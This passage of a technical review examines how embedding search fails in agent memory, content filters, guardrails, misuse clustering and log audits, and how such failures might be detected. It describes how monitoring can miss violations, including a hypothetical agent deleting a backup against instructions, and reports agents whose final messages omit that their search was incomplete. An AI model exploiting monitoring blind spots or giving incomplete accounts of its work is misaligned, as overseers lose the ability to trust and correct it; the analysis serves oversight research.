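Outdated memories can also lead to wrong answers. If a search returns both an old preference and its replacement, Xiang and colleagues count the retrieval as successful and treat a wrong answer as a failure to use the memories correctly, even though a better search might have prevented it. With Mem0 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, 53% of answers were correct when the search returned only the updated preference, compared with 26% when it returned both. The two groups contained different questions, so the old preference may not explain the whole difference. Jiang and colleagues would instead classify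 a wrong answer caused by other retrieved records as a retrieval error.

Some apparent misses also occur because the information was lost before the search. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, Mem0 had recorded that a user bought a new tennis racket from a sports shop downtown. A later update kept the racket but dropped the shop, so no search could find where the user had bought it. Xiang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues look for the evidence in the retrieved text, so lost information can look like a miss. Garg and colleagues avoid this by first checking everything in memory.

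Replacing a step with a perfect version is more informative than sorting errors by hand. Shen and colleagues replaced retrieval this way and measured how well the agent filled in the tool's settings. They used an F1 score out of 100, which falls when the agent supplies wrong values or omits necessary ones.

| Memories given to the agent | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0 |
| Best embedding search | 29.9 |
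| Best combined keyword and embedding search | 30.7 |
| Exactly the right memories | 53.8 |

Perfect retrieval helped a great deal, but it closed only about a third of the gap between the best search method's score and a perfect score. Although Shen and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, much of the remaining difficulty must come from using the memories.

Jiang and colleagues ran a similar test on every step of their own system. It answered 467 of 1,711 questions wrongly, and they could trace 394 of these failures to a step. Of the traced failures, retrieval caused 34%, writing the records 18%, updating them 10%, and the answering step the remaining 38%. For this system, at least, improving only the search or only the model would leave most failures unfixed.

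### Declining to answer from memory

A memory system that retrieves little can still score well on questions that have no answer, because it will often decline to answer whether or not the answer is in its store. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, Mem0 correctly declined 97% of the questions that the conversation had never addressed, the highest share of any system, but it also had the lowest overall accuracy, at 52%.

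Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test of abstention in *LongMemEval-V2*, a benchmark of what an agent has learned about several websites from records of up to about 500 earlier tasks. They rewrote some answerable questions to include a false assumption, which the model must identify.

Suppose a guest asks an agent which form to fill in to get the Wi-Fi password by email, but according to the agent's notes, reception gives it out only in person. Replying "I have no note about that form" would not identify the false assumption. The agent has to retrieve the note about reception and recognise that it contradicts the question. A question like this tests both the search and the decision to decline.

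On the benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 42.8% of all questions correctly when it used a simple embedding search over 100 earlier tasks. When Wu and colleagues gave the same model the right excerpts and summary notes, it correctly answered 82.5% of the questions that contained no false assumptions. The two sets of questions differ slightly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the search missed much of the necessary evidence.

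Storing the records as files and having a coding agent search them worked better. With instructions and tools designed for the job, the agent raised accuracy to 74.9%, but it took an average of 108 seconds per question, compared with 0.1 seconds for the simple search.

Agents can also invent information that is missing from memory. In Shen and colleagues' tests, the largest errors involved settings that the user had never specified. The agent should have used the tool's default value, but it often made up a plausible one, sometimes influenced by irrelevant parts of the conversation.

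### When an error is written back

A single miss can become a lasting error if the agent saves its wrong answer. Suppose a search for the guest Wi-Fi password misses the note "Lobby network key: heron-42", and the agent wrongly tells a guest to sign in at reception to get the password. It then saves the note "Guests get the Wi-Fi password by signing in at reception."

When the next guest asks, the false note is likely to outrank the correct one because its wording is closer to the question. The assistant then repeats the mistake, this time with a saved note that supports it. If it saves another version of the note each time, the copies can fill the top k results, as copies of a false claim did in one of the previous section's experiments.

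Jiang and colleagues measured the beginning and end of this process separately, but not how often an agent saves a wrong answer after a miss. After planting a miss, they asked the question once and left the memory unchanged, so the 45% error rate applies to a one-off miss. They changed facts by editing records, so the 80% that persisted did not come from failed searches.

Multiplying the two percentages would not fill this gap, because some wrong answers after a miss may state that the user never mentioned the fact. Saving that statement could still mislead the agent, but probably less than saving a false password.

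The other benchmarks don't measure the full cycle either. Garg and colleagues prevent test questions from changing the memory, and Wu and colleagues load all the earlier tasks before asking any questions. Both designs make systems easier to compare because question order doesn't affect the results, but they also prevent errors from accumulating.

The risk depends partly on what the extraction step saves. The version of Mem0 that Deng and colleagues tested had instructions to save only facts from the user's messages, so it would not save the assistant's wrong answer unless the user repeated it. But the same rule made it discard the assistant's list of recommended music venues in Portland, so it couldn't recall them when the user asked later.

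Jiang and colleagues' system saves statements from both sides of the conversation and keeps the original conversation and earlier versions of each record, so some errors can be repaired. After learning that an answer was wrong, the model corrected 67% of the failures caused by changed facts, within five attempts, in some cases by rewriting a record from the original conversation. That method may not work for an error the agent has written back to memory, because the original conversation contains the agent's wrong answer, and rewriting the record from it could reproduce the mistake.

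## What can monitors and auditors miss when they rely on search?

Monitors and auditors who rely on search can miss a violation and never find out. A guest who gets the wrong Wi-Fi password will come back and complain, but when search misses a log, no one reads it, so no one knows there is anything to complain about.

Overseers use embeddings in three main ways. A content filter can retrieve past decisions to judge a new message, a safety team can group similar conversations to look for misuse, and an auditor can search an agent's logs. Few studies have directly measured how often embedding misses lead to wrong verdicts or unread records. The table separates measured results from inferences.

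| Use | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Judging content by past cases | Errors when the library of cases is small, unbalanced or repetitive, or when the embeddings are poor | Errors caused by index misses |
| Grouping conversations | How often artificial conversations reach the right topic | How often rare misuse ends up in a harmless-looking group |
| Searching logs | Misses in similar searches of other collections | Misses in real audits of agents' logs |

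### Judging new content by past cases

Platforms often change their rules about what people may post, and retraining a filter each time is slow. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, describe a filter called CaseLaw that looks up past decisions instead. They developed it at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. It judges a post as follows:

1. A model called NoteCap extracts the post's topic, its main claim and the phrases most likely to break a rule.
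2. An embedding model turns this extract into a vector.
3. An approximate search finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of 40,000 posts that moderators have labelled.
4. Each case counts as one vote for its label, but only if its similarity to the post reaches a threshold set for that case.
5. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, a person reviews the post.

The last step is a useful safeguard, because a post unlike any past case goes to a person. It doesn't help when the search misses the right cases and finds others that qualify. Suppose a smaller filter uses the three nearest cases to judge a post that breaks the rules. These are the four nearest cases in its library:

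| Case | Label | Similarity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | violation | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| B | violation | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| C | safe | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| D | safe | 0.83 | 0.80 |

An exact search returns A, B and C, and the filter blocks the post by two votes to one. If an approximate index misses A, the search returns B, C and D, and the filter allows the post by two votes to one. No person reviews the post, because all three cases reached their thresholds.

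One experiment by Lu and colleagues comes close to measuring ranking misses, though they did not measure index misses. They ran the filter on 1,000 safe and 1,000 violating posts about conflict between men and women. The filter caught 64.6% of the violations when the embedding model received the posts' raw content and 85.2% when it received NoteCap's extracts. No language model reads the retrieved cases, so the verdict depends only on which cases the search returns, their labels and their thresholds. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from retrieving better cases.

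The contents of the library matter just as much. With 40,000 varied cases split equally among the labels, the filter's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 83.8 out of 100. It fell to 64.0 with only 1,000 cases, and to 69.5 when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the score fell to 69.3, and recall for the label the filter handled worst fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. This is the crowding problem again, since a common label can win the vote just because more of its cases are nearby.

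A miss can also do lasting damage when the rules change, because moderators use embedding and keyword search to find and relabel the cases that a new rule affects. A case that this search misses keeps its old label and still counts as a vote under the old rule. Lu and colleagues don't report how often this happens. In their main test, a rule change altered the labels of 20% of the posts. CaseLaw's average recall fell only from 83.9% to 82.8%, while the best competing method's fell from 78.6% to 66.1%. But the dataset already contained the new labels, so the result may not reflect the effect of cases that a moderator's search would miss.

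### Rules that almost match

Other filters retrieve past experience and let a language model decide. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) studies one that the Chinese company Qiyuan Tech uses to check messages to and from language models. Its library holds about 105,000 short rules drawn from earlier decisions. For each message, the filter combines embedding and keyword search, reranks the results and puts the top ten into the prompt of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model.

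Sun and Zhang tested the filter on 934 risky and 566 harmless messages:

| Rules in the prompt | Risky messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 6.4% |
| Random | 90.9% | 4.4% |
| Retrieved | 98.8% | 7.1% |

The model missed 4.3% of risky messages when given no rules and 9.1% when given random ones, so a filter can do worse with the wrong rules than with none. Random rules are an imperfect stand-in for a failed search, though, because a failed search usually returns rules with some connection to the message.

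Retrieved rules cut the misses to 1.2% but led the model to flag about four more of the 566 harmless messages. For example, one person wrote that they had been so exhausted they put their head down on their desk and cried, and nobody noticed. The model correctly judged this harmless without any rules, but labelled it a risk after the search returned rules about mental-health risks that mentioned signs such as loneliness. A question about whether a poor family background affects dating also triggered a rule about discrimination.

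These rules covered roughly the right subject, but their conditions were too broad or left out exceptions. A better embedding model might not prevent such errors, because a message about crying alone resembles a rule about loneliness. Specifying in the rule when it doesn't apply seems more promising. Sun and Zhang offer these cases as illustrations and don't say how common they are.

Retrieving more rules helped only up to a point. The model chose the exact category for 65.8% of messages when given one rule, 82.1% when given ten and 79.2% when given 30.

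### Documents that change a guardrail's verdict

Retrieved text can also reach a monitor by accident. A guardrail is a model that labels a question or an answer as safe or unsafe. In a RAG system, it may receive the question with the retrieved documents attached, although harmless documents shouldn't affect whether the question is harmful.

She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested whether they do. They collected 6,795 harmful questions and used BM25 keyword search to find five Wikipedia passages for each. Five guardrails then judged every question with and without its passages. The researchers measured

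flip rate = number of verdicts that changed / number of verdicts

When the guardrails judged questions, an average of 10.9% of their verdicts changed, ranging from 3% to 24% between guardrails. On average, 72% of these changes were from correct to wrong. When the guardrails judged models' answers, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers checked 150 of those changes by hand, and 64% were for the worse.

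Guardrail verdicts changed even when the search returned relevant passages. Random passages changed them too, and for most guardrails a single passage had nearly as much effect as ten. When She and colleagues repeated the test with an embedding model called Contriever, fewer verdicts on questions changed, but the problem remained. But on a separate set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of verdicts changed, and two-thirds of those changes corrected a mistake.

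Neither remedy tested worked well. Telling the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents reduced the flip rate in most cases, but for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the changed verdicts on questions went from right to wrong. Having one guardrail reason for longer lowered its flip rate by only about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers. Developers can avoid the problem more directly by having the guardrail judge the original question before the program attaches any documents.

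### Grouping conversations to find misuse

Filters look for kinds of misuse that someone has already described. Anthropic built Clio, a system for studying how people use its Claude models, partly to find kinds that nobody had thought of. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A Claude model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for.
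2. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the vectors into groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. Claude reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
5. Analysts browse the titles, and authorised safety staff investigate suspicious groups.

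Clio groups conversations with k-means instead of retrieving a top-k list for a query, but it has a similar weakness. K-means puts every conversation into a group, however poorly it fits. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is about embezzling from an employer, and the nearest group contains 100 ordinary conversations about bookkeeping. The group's title will describe bookkeeping, so an analyst has no reason to open the group and won't read the conversation about embezzling.

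Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They warn that Clio can group rare topics badly, isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio also normally deletes small groups to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's privacy, gives fewer than 50 conversations as an example of a small group. Anthropic turns this step off for safety investigations, so its staff can still see a small group of harmful conversations if k-means forms one.

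Clio is better at finding misuse spread over many conversations. It found a large group of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many different accounts, and the accounts turned out to be a spam network. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time would probably have missed the network.

For each of Clio's groups, Anthropic also compared the average level of concern, as rated by a Claude model, with the share of conversations that its existing safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and groups where the two measures disagreed revealed both false alarms and violations that the classifiers often missed. According to Anthropic's announcement of the system, *Clio* (2024), the company did not use Clio's output to take automatic action against accounts. That protects users whose conversations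 are put in the wrong group, but it doesn't bring unread conversations to anyone's attention.

### What Clio's accuracy figures measure

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It placed 94% of 19,476 ordinary conversations under the right one of 20 topics. Accuracy varied little across 15 languages, from 92.7% for Georgian to 95.4% for English. This is a good result, given the language bias of many embedding models. A possible reason is that Clio embeds Claude's summaries instead of the users' own words.

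Clio's accuracy was 84% on 19,488 conversations about 18 concerning topics, such as illegal drug manufacturing. Tamkin and colleagues think some of the decline came from overlapping topics and from test data that was poorer because Claude was reluctant to write such conversations. They report results by language only for the ordinary conversations, so we don't know whether Clio detects misuse equally well in all 15 languages.

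The 84% doesn't mean that Clio would miss 16% of misuse. All the conversations in that test were concerning, so one placed under the wrong topic was still among other concerning ones, where an analyst would probably look. But each topic had about 1,000 examples, which made the test much easier than finding a handful of harmful conversations among a million ordinary ones. A more relevant test would hide a few concerning conversations in a large collection of ordinary ones and count how many ended up in groups with suspicious titles.

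The researchers also checked groups of real conversations by hand and found that about 3% of each group didn't clearly belong there. Some information was lost before the grouping, when the conversations were summarized. If a long conversation covered several subjects, its summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests, although it usually kept the more harmful ones.

Google researchers have since built a similar system without embeddings. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *CALLIOPE*, argue that turning a detailed summary into a vector loses information. In their system, a language model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. It then proposes topics based on the most common keywords and assigns each summary to one topic or none. The system repeats the process within each group, including the group that fit no topic.

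An auditor could read that leftover group, which k-means doesn't provide. However, the topics come from common keywords, so rare misuse may not get its own topic, and the model could still assign it to a harmless one. Cohen and colleagues found that their topics matched known labels better than those of Urania, an embedding-based system with formal privacy guarantees, but they didn't measure how much misuse an analyst would find.

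### Searching an agent's logs

An agent's log records its instructions, its reasoning, the tools it called and what they returned. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide led by the UK's AI Security Institute, recommends starting by reading a sample of logs that includes long and short ones, successes and failures, and extra examples of rare but important categories. Researchers can also let a language model explore the whole database with RAG or other search tools. But the guide treats exploration as a source of ideas and warns that rigorous evidence requires systematic analysis.

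In its main example, researchers had 1,247 logs of AI agents attempting cybersecurity challenges, and scores were unexpectedly low. They read a few logs and found that some agents had refused to carry out key steps. To estimate how common this was, they searched for messages containing "dangerous", "not able" or "sorry". The search found a few cases, but further reading showed that models refused in many ways, and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious keywords. Anyone who trusted the keyword count would have blamed too many of the low scores on a lack of ability.

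Embedding search could find refusals with different wording, but it can miss records for other reasons. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an agent ever deleted a backup after someone had told it not to:

1. The program cuts each log into chunks. In one log, the instruction to keep the backup is in one chunk, and the command that deleted it comes 40 steps later in another.
2. Neither chunk describes the whole event. The second consists mostly of file names, so its vector is far from the auditor's query.
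3. Chunks in which agents discuss backup rules resemble the query more closely and fill the top k.
4. The auditor reads these harmless discussions and reports that no agent broke the rule.

This example is invented, and no study has counted how often this happens in real audits. The closest measurement comes from *OBLIQ-Bench* (2026), a set of five search tasks in which the relevant texts show a pattern without stating it. One kind of query is for chat logs that demonstrate a particular failure. Language models that reason before answering reliably recognised the relevant texts when shown them, but even sophisticated search systems failed to return most of those texts.

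### How much can the top results contain?

Even a perfect search finds only a fraction of the relevant logs if the auditor reads too few results. Suppose 400 of a million logs matter and the auditor reads the top 100. Then

share found ≤ logs read / logs that matter = 100 / 400 = 25%

If all 100 results are relevant, the auditor has found 25% of the 400 relevant logs. If only 30 are relevant, the auditor has found 7.5% and left 370 unread. By most standards this is still an excellent search. A random sample of 100 logs would contain 0.04 relevant ones on average, so the search did 750 times better than chance.

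The limit matters a great deal when the auditor needs to know how often something happened, which users it affected or whether a fix worked. One log is enough to prove that it happened at all, so the limit hardly matters for that question. An auditor who reads 400 logs could find all 400 relevant ones, but only if the search ranks them ahead of every other log.

In practice, the auditor doesn't know that the number is 400. If the last few results are still relevant, that suggests more relevant logs lie just below the cut-off. If the last few are irrelevant, that is weaker evidence that the search found everything, because a ranking error can put a relevant log anywhere. Sampling the unread logs is a more reliable check.

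### Judging documents is easier than finding them

An auditor can also ask an AI agent to find every relevant document. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested this on ten collections of about 4,700 to 291,000 documents, of which roughly 4% to 8% were relevant. The tasks included finding medical papers that report a particular drug reaction and legal passages that cite a particular case. The agents could run programs and read files, but they relied on rules they wrote and on helper agents, not on embeddings, so the results concern search in general. None of the collections consisted of agents' logs.

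When an agent received only 100 documents, half of them relevant, it judged them well, with an F1 score between 92.9 and 94.0 depending on the model. When the agents searched half of each full collection, the best F1 score was 64.4.

This comparison exaggerates the difficulty of finding documents. Suppose a model accepts 95% of relevant documents and 5% of irrelevant ones. If half of the documents are relevant, its F1 score is 95. If only 50 in 1,000 are relevant, it accepts 47.5 relevant and 47.5 irrelevant documents on average, and its score drops to about 66 even though it has read every document. Zhang and colleagues also note that scarcer targets can lower precision.

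Recall is a fairer measure of how well a system finds relevant documents, because the number of irrelevant documents doesn't directly affect it. The table shows results for half-size versions of the collections. GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, and Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The last row shows results for a simple program that uses a cheaper model to read every document.

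| Agent | Tokens used, relative to the collection | Precision | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.06 times | 64.9% | 62.8% | $36 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.08 times | 65.0% | 69.6% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.56 times | 60.9% | 81.9% | $317 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading everything | 1.61 times | 43.5% | 80.8% | $29 |

The two Codex agents read a small sample of the documents, wrote rules for identifying relevant ones, and applied those rules to the rest. This takes little compute, but it misses relevant documents that the rules don't cover. In one task, the agents had to find computer programs that a judge had rejected. GPT-6.1-Sol ran the programs on the sample inputs it had, but 221 of the 305 rejected programs passed those tests and failed only on hidden ones. It missed 197 of those 221.

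The rules also worked less well in larger collections. When the researchers used the full collections instead of a tenth of each, recall fell from 80.0% to 48.4% for GPT-6.1-Sol and from 84.3% to 53.1% for GPT-6-Astra. On the largest collection, 98.9% of the documents never appeared in anything GPT-6.1-Sol read, and it found only 17.7% of the relevant documents.

Claude Opus 5.5 usually divided the documents among dozens of helper agents running a smaller model, and its recall fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%. On the largest collection, it found 79.7% of the relevant documents. But reading more also led to errors. The helpers there marked 5,161 documents as "uncertain", and the main agent added them all to its answer after checking 30, so barely half of the documents it returned were relevant.

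An auditor who reads only an agent's final message may not learn how much the agent skipped. In 184 of 200 runs, the Codex agents' final messages never mentioned that the search was not exhaustive. In 72 of 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5's messages included a warning that results might be incomplete, and in 27 more they mentioned some other limitation. An auditor can avoid this problem by recording which documents the agent opened.

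The program that read everything matched Claude Opus 5.5's recall for less than a tenth of the cost, although more than half of the documents it returned were irrelevant. Zhang and colleagues suggest having a stronger model check its results. An auditor can therefore do without search when the records are short. But agents' logs can be much longer. The AI Security Institute's guide describes test runs of up to 2.5 million tokens each, so an auditor with many such logs may still need search to decide which parts to read.

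## Can a system tell that a search has just failed?

A search program can flag some of its own failures, but the checks tested so far miss many of them and raise false alarms. The checks that need the least computation use only the similarity scores, which the search has already produced. Checks that read the results or run another search for comparison need more.

### A minimum for the top score

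Programs usually treat a search as failed if even the best result scores below a fixed threshold, say 0.8. *The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) notes that LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular toolkits for building RAG systems, filter results by such thresholds. The paper tested this approach with 11 search methods (BM25 keyword search and ten embedding models) on 28 datasets, and counted a search as successful if at least one of its top 25 results was relevant.

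Their measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen successful search gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failed one. Suppose two successful searches have confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and two failed ones have 0.8 and 0.6. The successful search scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect check scores 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

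AUROC covers every possible threshold, so a value near 0.5 means no threshold works well. Calibrating the cosine, as Tacheny did, would not help, because it passes the scores through an increasing curve, which leaves the searches in the same order.

On four datasets of fairly ordinary searches, the top score's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. On the 12 datasets of BRIGHT, the benchmark of questions that require reasoning, it was between 0.52 and 0.61 for every method. Holdcroft and colleagues say this is because embeddings measure how close texts are in subject, while these questions also set conditions that the answer must meet. A text about a city's population in 2020 closely matches a question about its population in 1950, but doesn't answer it. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) reports similar AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.546 for three embedding models.

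### Does one result stand out?

The spread of the scores is a better signal. When a search finds the right text, that text often scores well above the rest, while a failed search tends to return many texts with similar scores. Holdcroft and colleagues tested several ways to measure this, including:

score gap = s₁ − s_k

σ = √( [(s₁ − μ)² + … + (s_k − μ)²] / k )

NQC = σ / (average size of the k scores)

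LSMV = s₁ × σ

Here s₁ is the highest of the k results' scores, s_k is the lowest, μ is their average and σ is their standard deviation. NQC stands for "normalized query commitment" and LSMV for "linearized score magnitude and variance".

The two searches below are invented. Both have a top score of 0.85, so a threshold on that score can't distinguish them.

| | Scores | Gap | σ | NQC | LSMV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
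| Search X | 0.85, 0.70, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.077 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| Search Y | 0.85, 0.84, 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.012 |

For search X, the gap is 0.85 − 0.65 = 0.20. The average score is 0.70 and the squared differences from it add up to 0.03, so σ is √(0.03/5), or 0.077. For search Y, the squared differences add up to 0.001, so σ is √(0.001/5), or 0.014. All four measures give more confidence in X.

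The table shows the AUROC of the top score and the gap for five of the 11 methods. TEMPO is a set of 12 datasets whose questions include conditions about time.

| Method | Ordinary: top score | Gap | TEMPO: top score | Gap | BRIGHT: top score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.701 | 0.695 | 0.472 | 0.526 | 0.611 | 0.622 |
| BGE | 0.749 | 0.805 | 0.626 | 0.701 | 0.538 | 0.608 |
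| Qwen | 0.698 | 0.787 | 0.536 | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.653 |
| Instructor-Large | 0.583 | 0.724 | 0.563 | 0.664 | 0.534 | 0.619 |
| ReasonIR | 0.621 | 0.626 | 0.544 | 0.638 | 0.520 | 0.611 |

The gap beat the top score for all ten embedding models in all three groups. The choice of spread measure mattered much less, usually changing the AUROC by at most about 0.02. The gap may do better partly because subtraction cancels anything that raises all of a query's scores equally. But on BRIGHT, even the best measure had an AUROC below 0.66.

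Cases where the gap misleads are easy to construct. Searching the three-text office handbook for the guest password returned scores of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, a gap of 0.36, although none of the texts contained the password. The text about staff passwords stood out because it was on nearly the right subject. If five stored texts all gave the right password in similar words, their scores would be almost equal and the small gap would wrongly suggest a failure.

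### Slightly better answers

Holdcroft and colleagues also tested whether the gap helps a system decide which questions to answer. They gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model the top five documents for each of 1,384 BRIGHT questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows accuracy, averaged over 14 search methods, when the system answers only the questions with the highest confidence.

| Share of questions answered | Chosen by top score | Chosen by gap |
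|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.8% | 74.1% |
| 25% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 64.5% | 68.8% |
| All | 63.5% | 63.5% |

The gap helps, but a system has to leave 90% of the questions unanswered to raise accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The gap predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.573, compared with 0.513 for the top score. One likely reason is that the quality of a search only partly determines whether the answer is correct. The researchers told the model never to refuse, so after a bad search it could still answer correctly from what it had learned in training. It could also misread a good document.

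The averages also combine very different results from different embedding models. With Qwen2, the 10% of questions with the highest top scores had an accuracy of 39.1%, far below the 65.8% for all questions. Choosing the 10% by the gap instead gave 76.8%. With RaDeR, a model trained for reasoning tasks, the top score did better than the gap, at 72.5% against 66.7%. Anyone who wants to use either signal should test it with their own embedding model.

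### Training a predictor

A program can also learn from past searches which patterns of scores go with failure. Veselý, Průšek and Franc (2026), in *Your Retriever Already Knows*, built a program that does this for a Czech nuclear regulator that can't send its documents to outside AI services. Most of the 24 numbers it uses describe the shape of the list of scores, such as how quickly the scores fall. Others describe the query, such as its length.

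They tested it on eight collections of document pages with 14,514 queries. A search counted as successful if the results included a page that fully answered the query. The top score alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.593. The trained predictor reached 0.856 and took about two milliseconds per query.

That figure requires training on more than a thousand labelled queries from the same collection. On collections left out of training, the AUROC fell to 0.706. A version using 13 of the 24 numbers reached 0.719, but the researchers chose those 13 because they did best on this same test, so the true figure is probably lower.

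*The Fusion Tax* (Chauhan and Agarwal, 2026) offers one reason why such predictors work poorly on new collections, which is that the same signal can be a good sign on one collection and a bad sign on another. Chauhan and Agarwal trained a predictor on 17 signals for a related problem, predicting when a combination of keyword and embedding search ranks relevant documents lower than the better of the two methods alone. A large gap between the first two embedding scores was a good sign on four collections but a bad sign on another, where keyword search was about as good as embedding search. In all, 11 of the 17 signals changed direction between collections. The average AUROC was 0.63 on the collection used for training and 0.59 on others, where it ranged from 0.49 to 0.74.

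### Questions that need several passages

Some questions can't be answered from a single passage. To find the birthplace of a film's director, a search may have to return one passage with the director's name and another with their birthplace. If it finds only the first, the results look relevant but don't contain the answer.

Bacellar (2026), in *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, counts a multi-hop search as successful only if every necessary passage is in the top five results. The system searches once, uses the first results to write further queries, and has a language model judge the candidates. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, 39.5% of searches still failed.

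Bacellar's predictor estimates the probability of success as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w₉x₉ + b)))

where x₁ to x₉ are nine measurements, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Five measurements come from the scores of the first search, including the top score and its ratio to the average of the top 50. Three come from the follow-up searches. The last is the number of words in the question, which turned out to be the most useful on MuSiQue, probably because longer questions tend to need more steps.

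The failure rate fell from 39.5% to 24.9% when the system answered only the 70% of questions with the highest estimates, and to 20.6% when it answered only the top half. The predictor needs no additional language model calls.

The predictor helped about as much with plain embedding search, which failed on 62.1% of the same questions, as with the more elaborate system. Averaged over every possible share of questions answered, it raised plain search's success rate by 19 percentage points over choosing questions at random, from 36.6% to 55.6%. The more elaborate system gained 21 points, from 57.6% to 79.0%. Bacellar concludes that plain search's failures are harder to predict, but plain search also started from a much lower success rate.

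Choosing the threshold is difficult too. The obvious rule is to take the lowest threshold that keeps failures below a target on a set of practice questions. Bacellar tested this rule on 2,000 random splits of 1,000 questions into practice and test halves. The cautious rule in the table allows a threshold only if the upper limit on its failure rate, at 90% confidence, is below the target.

| Target failure rate | Obvious rule: exceeded target | Questions answered | Cautious rule: exceeded target | Questions answered |
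|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56.1% of trials | 79.5% | 6.3% of trials | 64.1% |
| 25% | 60.7% | 67.5% | 7.3% | 42.2% |
| 20% | 64.0% | 51.4% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

The obvious rule exceeded its target more than half the time, because it tends to pick thresholds that did well on the practice questions partly by luck. The cautious rule mostly stayed within its target, but with about 500 practice questions and a target of 20%, it usually found no acceptable threshold and so answered no questions.

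### Checks that read the results

A program can report a failure when even the reranker's best score is low, as in Chandradevan and colleagues' tests with agents. But a reranker scores only the texts that the first search returns. *OBLIQ-IR* (2026), which trains an embedding model for queries that match relevant texts only indirectly, found that 178 of 254 queries in a dataset called Congress had no relevant document in the top ten before or after reranking. The paper attributes this to relevant documents missing from the 100 candidates. Low scores for every candidate could still serve as a warning.

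A warning based on low reranker scores is only as reliable as the reranker. Chauhan and Agarwal used a reranker to reorder the top 30 results on seven collections. Ranking quality rose from 0.666 to 0.808 on a COVID-19 research collection, but fell from 0.595 to 0.479 on ArguAna, where the task is to find the best counterargument to an argument. Low reranker scores would probably be a poor sign of failure on such a task. Reranking also took about 1.6 seconds per query on a desktop-class computer without a separate graphics card, while a keyword search took 1 to 4 milliseconds.

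A language model can judge the results instead. Veselý and colleagues had a Qwen3.5 model read the retrieved pages and rate from 0 to 100 whether they were sufficient. This method took 6.3 seconds per query and had an AUROC of 0.649 on the eight collections, compared with 0.856 for the trained predictor.

The judge did much better on the nuclear regulator's documents, with an AUROC of 0.884 on a sample of 200 queries. Many of those queries asked about subjects that the documents didn't cover, and a missing subject is easier to notice than a partial answer. Adding the judge's rating to the 24 other numbers gave an AUROC of 0.911 for the top five results. However, all the queries about the regulator's documents were artificial, so real users' questions may be harder to classify.

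A check that takes less work is to run the whole system several times and look for disagreement between the answers. This can catch a language model that is guessing, but not a search that consistently returns the same wrong evidence. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) ran a system that searches a graph of linked facts five times per question. The five runs started from almost the same points in the graph. Among the wrong answers, greater overlap in the evidence went with greater agreement between answers, which made the errors harder to detect by looking for disagreement.

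### When does a second search help?

Another check is to run a different search method and compare the results. Even if an embedding search and a keyword search return the same texts, both may have failed for the same reason.

In the three-text handbook, a keyword search for "What is the Wi-Fi password for guests?" would return text A, which contains "Wi-Fi" and "password", and text B, which contains "guests". The embedding search returned the same two texts, and neither contains the password. Adding "Lobby network key: heron-42" wouldn't change either result, because it shares no important words with the question and had the lowest similarity score.

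Chauhan and Agarwal counted how often BM25 keyword search and a BGE embedding model found at least one relevant document in the top ten. Their counts show how often keyword search also failed when embedding search did:

| Collection | Embedding search failed | Share of those where keyword search also failed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific citations | 40.2% | 83% |
| Financial questions | 35.9% | 82% |
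| Medicine and nutrition | 30.0% | 78% |
| Counterarguments | 14.6% | 66% |
| Scientific claims | 14.3% | 63% |
| Duplicate questions | 1.9% | 47% |

On the harder collections, keyword search found something relevant in only about a fifth of the cases where embedding search failed. When both searches fail, they can still return different texts, and a system could treat that disagreement as a warning. The counts don't measure how often two failed searches disagree.

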